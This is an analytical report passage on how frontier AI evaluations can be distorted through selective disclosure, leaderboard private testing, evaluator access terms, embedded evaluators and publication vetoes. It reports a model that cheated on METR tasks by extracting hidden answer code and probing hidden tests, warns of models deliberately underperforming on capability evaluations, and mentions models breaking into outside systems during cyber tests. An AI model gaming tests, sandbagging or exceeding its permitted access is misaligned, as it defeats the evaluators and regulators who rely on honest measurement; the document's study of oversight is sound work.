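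It matters that the party can decide how much research to do as it goes. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* studies a party whose research effort is also hidden but, as Felgenhauer and Schulte describe the model, must be fixed in advance. The decision-maker can then work out how much research the party would have chosen, and expects to see all the results. In equilibrium, the party discloses everything and does more research than it would if its effort were visible.

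All these models assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this assumption in a laboratory with 324 people. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

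In one experiment, senders chose whether to reveal a number to receivers, who had to guess it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Silence benefited them because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Over 45 rounds, play reached the predicted outcome only when people swapped roles at random and learned the true number after every round; general statistics about how often senders disclosed were not enough. Professional regulators may do better than these volunteers, but they seldom get that kind of feedback, since an unreported test result may never come out.

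Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. A company that hires three auditors and publishes only the most favourable report is reporting selectively, just as if it had run three tests and published only the best score. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

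*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a contract under which the developer could block publication of an evaluator's findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the evaluator's visit. This would restore part of the unravelling argument, because the absence of a report would be some evidence that the findings were unfavourable. That evidence would be weaker than in Milgrom's game, since a developer might also block a report to protect a trade secret.

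### Private tests on a public leaderboard

One of the best-measured cases of selective reporting in AI involves a popularity ranking rather than a dangerous-capability evaluation. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and its ranking is very influential in the press and the industry.

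Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing under code names, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the first three months of 2025, including the models' answers to questions about their identity. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 10 private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. The site didn't require companies to publish scores for every version they tested.

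If a developer tests several versions of a model and reports only the highest score, that score will be inflated on average, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose each score is a common average plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of two scores is then on average 0.56σ too high, the highest of 10 is 1.54σ too high, and the highest of 27 is 2σ too high. The lowest score is too low by the same amounts, so a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could report that one instead.

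The gain in points depends on the spread, σ, and the dispute began over its value. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures can't be right for the same σ, because adding versions can only increase the gain. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks to zero as new visitors vote.

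Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without disclosing that the entries were identical, and received scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that is allowed to keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and chance is a less likely explanation for that gap.

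Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses these ties and says its authors learned of the private testing by submitting a model themselves.

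New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between versions. Arena thinks helping companies find their best version is good, which seems reasonable for a ranking of products. A developer that tests 10 versions for dangerous abilities and releases the safest has also behaved well, provided that a new test confirms the result. But it is misleading if the developer reports the safest version's results and releases a different version.

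Something like this happened with Llama 4. Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard, but users who tried the public model couldn't see why. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the site may have been slightly different from the public one, "optimized for conversationality".

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies may still test several private versions, but a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one on the site. Once Arena begins testing a public model, nobody can cancel the test, and Arena publishes the score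 regardless of the result. Most dangerous-capability evaluations have no such rule against cancelling tests or withholding results.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring rule can change a result substantially even when the evaluator hides nothing. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check.

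METR had to decide what to do with these attempts, and worked out the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. That is about four and a half doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the choice of rule can change the result by as much as a year and a half of progress would. At 11.3 hours, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks.

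None of the rules for scoring cheating is obviously right. A model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a task it cheated on. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide.

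The best way to score cheating depends on the danger being tested. In a test of whether a model could take over weeks of AI research, cheating should probably count as failure, because research needs real results. An evaluator worried about hacking might reasonably treat cheating as a sign of skill.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It also thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the setup may have influenced the figures before anyone chose a rule.

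METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, which gave all three results and explained why they differ. A developer could have published only the 11.3 hours in a risk report, or only the 270 hours in an advertisement, and either figure would have been a true result of the same test.

### Repair and tuning

A score can also change between the first test and the report because the developer fixed a problem. Safety tests are meant to prompt such fixes, and retesting afterwards is legitimate. But developers can also improve the score without fixing the problem. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers who change their training after a worrying result to address the fundamental issue, rather than superficially change how the model scores on the available tests.

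Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran. The laboratory measurements were accurate but didn't reflect the cars' emissions on the road. Similarly, if a developer trains a model directly on an auditor's tasks, the model may pass those tasks without doing as well on others. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, but a developer can train on test material by accident.

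An outsider can tell repair from tuning to the test by checking whether the improvement carries over to tests the developer hasn't seen. Suppose a filter lets through 40 of 100 dangerous requests. The developer changes it, and it now lets through only 5 of the same 100. An evaluator then writes 100 new requests of the same kind, and the old filter lets through about 40 of those too. If the new filter lets through 8 of the new requests, the repair worked, but if it lets through 37, the developer has fitted the filter to the original test. Chance alone could explain the difference between 5 and 8, or between 37 and 40, but not the difference between 8 and 37.

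Singh and colleagues produced a narrow gain by fine-tuning a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of data from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks showed only limited benefits. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would raise a score on the leaderboard. The experiment does show that a model can double its score on one test without getting much better in general.

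Models can be made to score low on dangerous-capability evaluations while keeping their general ability. A model might also do this on its own. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, a 2026 paper, warns that a model that selectively underperformed could stay below the capability thresholds that regulators use.

Repeated repairs can turn into selective reporting. A developer that makes a trivial change and tests again has in effect run the same test twice. If it continues until the model passes, the regulator sees that the final version passed but not how many earlier versions failed. A report that lists every retest, and what changed before each one, would let the regulator judge whether the developer fixed the model or kept retesting until it passed by chance.

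Even a developer that never trains on the tests can end up with models fitted to them. Shevlane and colleagues point out that if companies drop the training methods whose models fail and keep those whose models pass, some of the remaining methods may produce models that only appear safe. They expect this selection to have a weaker effect than training directly on the tests. It would also be harder to notice, because each decision to drop a failing model would look like good practice.

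## Who decides which evaluators get in, and on what terms

An outsider who wants to know how many versions of a model failed before one passed needs records of the earlier tests, which usually only the developer can provide. The developer also controls access to the model before release, and an evaluator it turns away has to wait and test the public product as any customer would. With a few legal exceptions, developers therefore choose who examines them, and their terms limit what an evaluator can find.

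### What access consists of

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, split access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has.

An evaluator with black-box access can send requests to the model and read its answers, which is enough to find obvious dangerous abilities and easy ways around the safeguards. If the safeguards are turned off, the evaluator can also rule out most refusals as the cause of a failure. Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, can help show whether the remaining failures occurred because the model lacked the skill, stopped early or deliberately underperformed.

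Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and usually lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data to find the upper limit of its ability. The evaluator may also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, an evaluator who sees the probabilities may be able to read that figure from a single attempt. Without them, the evaluator would need about 2,100 attempts to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point, since √(0.3 × 0.7 / 2,100) is 0.01. This works only for short answers, because a longer task such as a simulated cyberattack takes thousands of steps and has no single probability to look up.

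White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter the model's internal calculations. Researchers have used it on models that anyone can download and found harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model by January 2026.

Information about the model can matter as much as access to it. An evaluator with the developer's internal results and transcripts can check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Without them, it may have to take the developer's word. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had no way to check. Staff can also describe unwritten practices, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) points out that an evaluator who talks to them can compare their accounts with the official documents.

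In a week or two, an evaluator can run the tests it already has, but it usually can't build a scaffold for the new model or repeat a test that broke. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release something rather different from what the evaluator tested.

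Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Interface, checkpoints, safeguards-off versions, reasoning traces | Outline of the training data, instructions given to the model, statements about internal tests, performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
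| AL2 | Fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, control over how the model chooses words | Settings and tools of the released product, detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full access to internal calculations, training with the evaluator's own objective | Full internal reports and transcripts, make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for models that are much more capable than the last. AL3 might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Regulators care most about those cases, so by this reasoning they should want AL3, which nobody had yet tried on a commercial model. The levels are a proposal based on public information about current practice. Charnock and colleagues believe they correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access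 in the EU Code, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

### What evaluators were getting at the start of 2026

Most evaluators did not have even AL1 access. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that most had the same access as ordinary users. Those who tested a model before launch rarely had it for more than a few weeks. Evaluators almost never received training data or even basic documents on how the developer had trained the model, and few saw reasoning traces. The exceptions were pilots with AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, an evaluator that focuses on deception by AI models. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the deepest of these pilots gave evaluators reasoning traces, a few internal documents, one staff interview and models with safeguards off.

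The label for a tester's level of access can hide some of these differences. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as part of black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count them as grey-box. A regulator who reads that testers had "black-box access" therefore has to ask whether they saw the traces.

Practical problems reduced the access further. Some developers allowed so few requests that testers struggled to run their evaluations. Others updated the model halfway through testing or, when their computers were busy, substituted a weaker version without telling the testers. The developers may not have intended to affect the results, but a slow, interrupted or weakened model will usually score lower, which makes it look less dangerous.

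The contracts were confidential, and each developer negotiated separately with each evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often declined to guarantee that they would not train on the evaluation data. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the tasks pass through the developer's computers. Without a guarantee, the evaluator may be giving the developer training material in exchange for access.

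OpenAI describes its own practice more favourably in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The company writes that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. This account is compatible with the survey, because a company can invite many testers and still give each of them little time or information.

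Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who sees next-word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and one who tests filters learns how to get past them. If an evaluator's computers are insecure, an attacker might get the same access. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Lawyers also worry because a court can order a company to hand over an outside expert's report, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach.

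The evaluator also has a reason to accommodate the developer, because it wants to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as implicit. The developer doesn't need to threaten the evaluator, since both know that the developer can choose another one next time.

### From informal tests to a report on four companies

METR has said that its pre-release tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits, although some outsiders believed they were. It regarded the work as informal pilots and research, and its agreements with the companies gave it no right to report its findings to anyone else.

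In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that AI companies were hardly using outside evaluators. Staff at METR, one such evaluator, thought the companies' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. They pointed out that METR could do some useful work with little effort, such as commenting on a company's evaluation plans or placing one employee inside the company to observe.

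METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a considerable advance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. Each also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about what its models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them.

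Asking four companies the same questions at the same time made their answers easier to compare. The exercise also covered models that the public could not yet use. But the companies were describing themselves, and a month was too short to check much of what they said. METR was also assessing something narrower than dangerous capabilities in general, namely the risk that AI agents working inside a company might act against its wishes. That risk depends on both what the models can do and how closely the company watches them.

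### Evaluators inside the companies

While preparing that report, METR also tried working inside a developer. An embedded evaluator usually works in the developer's offices and has much the same access to staff, documents and internal systems as an employee. By the end of August 2026, METR had taken part in one such engagement at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, where it worked with Redwood Research, another non-profit.

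| Engagement | Staff | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal monitoring, March 2026 | One from METR | Three weeks | Covered only some of the systems, with no commitment to repeat it |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood | Six days on site | No chance to query the model involved, and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One each from METR and Redwood | Three weeks | Escorted, on company devices, with no check that later repairs worked |

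In both monitoring reviews, outside reviewers found weaknesses that the companies had not known about. Neither review measured how well a model could carry out a cyberattack or help with a weapon. The reviews are therefore stronger evidence for using embedded access to examine safeguards than for using it to measure dangerous capabilities.

The incident investigation shows why it helps evaluators to be able to ask for more time and data. The evaluators had planned two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to further visits after early drafts of their report revealed gaps. It also gave them a fuller set of transcripts when they asked for one. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers in the monitoring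 review had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and help from some technical staff, but the devices they used never left the building.

For dangerous-capability tests, the main benefit of an embedded evaluator could be seeing the developer's own testing. Without running any new tests, an evaluator with access to the test logs could count the runs, see which checkpoints the developer tried and notice if a bad result was missing from the report. The evaluator would then know whether three reported clearances came from three tests or from 10.

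Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, so an evaluator who receives only the finished model is too late to warn about that period. This is a strong argument for earlier access, though a company could give evaluators early checkpoints without embedding them in its offices.

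### The promises of September and what followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

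The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that METR, SecureBio, RAND and others founded in December 2025, endorsed the idea and set minimum conditions. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the companies they assess and any payment that depends on the outcome. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends continuous assessments in which a developer grants any additional request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain to the evaluator.

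A developer that invites evaluators for one-off reviews may schedule them when it expects good news. Continuous access would deal with this problem. A fixed timetable also makes such timing harder, but it gives the company time to prepare. Another option is to hold a review whenever a model becomes much more capable or a safeguard fails, but outsiders then depend on the developer to report that this has happened. Permanent evaluators may grow too close to the people they work beside, so the paper suggests that colleagues who are not embedded should review their findings.

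Anthropic was the first to act on its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company equipment and a place in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they can use internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

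METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created three tiers, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. An evaluator especially well placed to judge biological risk therefore has some of the weakest terms. (Tests of biological abilities may need less inside access than reviews of monitoring, which would explain the narrower scope but not the need for permission.)

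OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a different subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's team of six, which is at OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for the two researchers in the summer's monitoring review.

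OpenAI will give Apollo and METR far more access than a week with an interface before launch. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. It will start by testing four claims against OpenAI's records, including the claim that training did not reward such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and will have access to checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring data.

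Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI says the access covers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. An employee can often follow an unexpected finding into another part of the company, but an evaluator whose access OpenAI has tailored to one subject may have to ask first, and OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may lead to something broader, as Mowshowitz hopes.

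Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows how easily an assessment can become help for the developer. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its work at OpenAI covers monitoring and debugging training runs. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a team that helps a company debug its training is in a weak position to judge that training for a regulator. Some of its findings could also make the next model more capable.

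Developers can also suspend access they have already given. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber testing of unreleased models after its models broke into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. It has since resumed the tests with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The pause had a good safety reason, but it also prevented outsiders from producing new evidence about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's unreleased models just after those abilities had caused harm.

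### How governments get in

The US government first gained access through agreements that the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. CAISI made further agreements in May 2026. An executive order followed in June and a testing framework in August, but the framework is voluntary, so it does not by itself let CAISI compel a company to provide a model.

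Voluntary testing can work well while developers want it. A company may value the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, some of which is secret and unavailable elsewhere. Early government testing may also make a release less controversial. These benefits are smaller for a company that doesn't expect a reassuring result, which is the kind of company a regulator most needs to test.

The European Union can require access to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can make a model's provider hand over documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable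 models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

For an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules. The Act's wording could allow access as deep as AL3, but the Commission would have to justify its request and would need experts who can use the access.

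The EU also encourages outside evaluation during ordinary development. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the Act. Under Appendix 3, a signatory must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed for the same risk. The second applies if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

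The second exception is understandable, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on this kind of assessment. But it also lets a reluctant company argue about who is qualified. The Code also doesn't cover every company, since Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed it when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, these developers must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with that part of the law, and could probably find it fully compliant without testing what any of its models can do.

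| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation from a developer | Yes | The developer |
| US testing framework | Yes | The government, which does the testing |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | By not signing, or under an exception | The developer |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Only at the risk of a fine | The Commission |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | No, if the law covers it | The developer |

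### When one government's testers are left out

A capable government tester may not get access to a model even when the developer is willing to provide it. Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring but did not receive Mythos 5.1. The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US testers go first. That request may not have been the only reason for AISI's exclusion, but AISI could do little about the request or the exclusion because it has no legal right to an American company's unreleased model.

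AISI had run successive models through the same cyber ranges, so the models' results were comparable. Every missing model leaves a gap in that series, and a test by another body using different tasks doesn't fill it. The UK institute also had more resources than CAISI. At the start of 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI had substantially less. If only one of them can test a model before release, it has to cover what both teams might have found.

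The White House also had an argument: a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software has military value, and a government may want to know what it can do before even a close ally finds out. The order matters less if the second tester also gets enough time before release. But when the whole testing period lasts only a week or two, the second tester can easily end up with no time to test.

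AISI kept some access and was still able to test OpenAI's two Astra models on Zero Energy. Its access evidently varies by company and by model, which makes it hard for the UK to plan.

### What pollution auditors in Gujarat showed

Even where the law requires an audit, as in Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn auditing into "rubber stamping". They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned about as much from advising the energy company Enron ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million) before Enron collapsed. They list other possible sources of funding, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works.

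The best evidence comes from a very different industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must have an environmental auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Traditionally the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else at about half of 473 plants for two years. They made three main changes:

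- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers returned to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Reports under the old system were largely worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

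The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest improvement. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face penalties. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But it demonstrates that auditors measuring the same kinds of plant can produce very different reports when the client no longer controls their fee.

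### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have a similar conflict of interest, because they hope for access to the next model much as auditors in Gujarat hoped for next year's contract. There is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as those auditors did. Several depend mainly on donations, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But donations remove only part of the pressure, because developers can still cut off an evaluator's access to their models.

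Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could pay evaluators from it. The fund would have to come with a right to test the model, because otherwise a developer could pay its share and give the evaluator only three days with a poor interface.

Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had many auditors, any of whom could measure the same chimney. AI evaluators are small, specialised organisations. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. A lottery that sent a deception specialist to assess virology would make the evidence worse. A regulator could draw at random from a short list of qualified teams for each danger, but for some dangers the list might contain only one name. The regulator would also have to prevent developers from rejecting the team assigned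 to them. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends.

Back-checks could work well if the developer keeps the tested checkpoint available. A second team could then repeat some of the tests on exactly the same model, whereas an engineer who returns to a chimney a few days later can't quite repeat the original measurement. But an AI report may rest on very few tests. Suppose a second team repeats each reading or test with a probability of one in five. An auditor who falsifies 10 readings has an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). An evaluator who weakens a single decisive test has only a 20% chance of having it checked, so a regulator should always repeat the tests on which the decision depends.

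A back-check also needs an agreed way to measure. The engineers in Gujarat could compare a reading with a numerical limit, but two honest AI evaluators may get very different scores from the same model if they elicit its capabilities differently. A regulator that punished every disagreement would discourage good elicitation, so it would first have to specify the method or accept the highest score that any competent team obtains.

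Repeating the experiment with AI companies would be unlikely to give so clear an answer. With six large developers, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get the new system. Even if all three produced more honest reports than the other three, a split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 10. Assigning the system to individual models rather than companies would provide more cases, but models from the same company share staff and methods, so they are not independent.

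Finally, the audits in Gujarat were compulsory, but most AI developers can still decline an evaluation. Until access is compulsory, a developer assigned a strict evaluator can refuse, and the reform would improve only the reports of companies willing to accept any evaluator.

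## Who sees the results

An honest evaluator with good access is of little use to a regulator who never learns what the evaluator found. Before a finding reaches the regulator, several people, most of whom work for the developer, can block it, delay it, cut parts of it or replace it with a summary.

### From the test team outward

Suppose a developer's test team finds, three weeks before a launch, that the new model took over a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. The team has the score, the transcripts, the tasks and the elicitation method. It can hold the finding back while it looks for a bug, and it decides how to word the finding for the company's leaders. "Completed the attack twice" and "did not complete the attack reliably" describe the same 10 runs, but an executive deciding whether to postpone the launch may react very differently to them.

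Once a company's leaders see the results, they can ask for more tests, strengthen the safeguards or keep the results inside the company until launch. At Anthropic, an officer decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of safety staff advises the executives, and a board committee oversees them.

If the developer shows the result to a contracted evaluator, a confidentiality agreement usually stops the evaluator from passing it on. The developer may also brief a government tester, whose superiors can classify the information or tell the tester not to publish it. Other developers mostly find out when the public does, although members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The public gets the system card, which lawyers and communications staff may have edited.

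The table shows who usually sees what when a developer runs the test itself. It is approximate because nobody has surveyed every case, and it is based on published reports and known contracts.

| | Score | Transcripts | Tasks | Elicitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's leaders | Yes, often summarized | On request | On request | In outline |
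| Contracted evaluator | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | In outline, if at all |
| Government tester | Depends on the agreement | Rarely | Depends on the agreement | In outline, if at all |
| EU AI Office | Yes, from companies that signed the EU Code | Samples | Described | Described |
| Other developers and the public | If published | Excerpts at most | Public benchmarks and a few samples | In part, if published |

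An outside evaluator starts with all four items and decides what to send the developer. The evaluator's control is limited, though, because the developer's computers process the model's inputs and outputs, and the contract may let the developer decide what the evaluator publishes.

### What the contracts allow

METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had done the evaluation under a standard confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, and said that none of the other reports on its website had needed this approval.

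In return for a veto over publication, OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning traces and answered questions about its training, which made the findings more reliable. An evaluator that tests the public product with an ordinary customer account doesn't need permission to publish, but it may not be able to tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or is deliberately underperforming.

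Developers can ask for several different rights over a report, and a reader's chance of noticing their use varies.

| Developer's right | What it can do with it | How a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft | Correct errors, argue about wording | Only if the evaluator describes the changes |
| Redact | Remove passages | If the evaluator marks the gaps |
| Delay | Hold the report until after launch | By comparing the dates of the test and the report |
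| Approve | Block the whole report | If someone announced the evaluation beforehand |
| Leave a joint exercise | Drop out after seeing the findings | If someone published the list of participants at the start |

A developer's right to approve a report can change what the report says, even if the developer never uses that right. An evaluator may leave a harsh sentence out of the draft because it expects the developer to object, and then neither side has a record of a cut.

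In METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. It first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy and made small edits in response to their comments.

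METR acknowledged that any company could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymize whatever was not already public. METR marked a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

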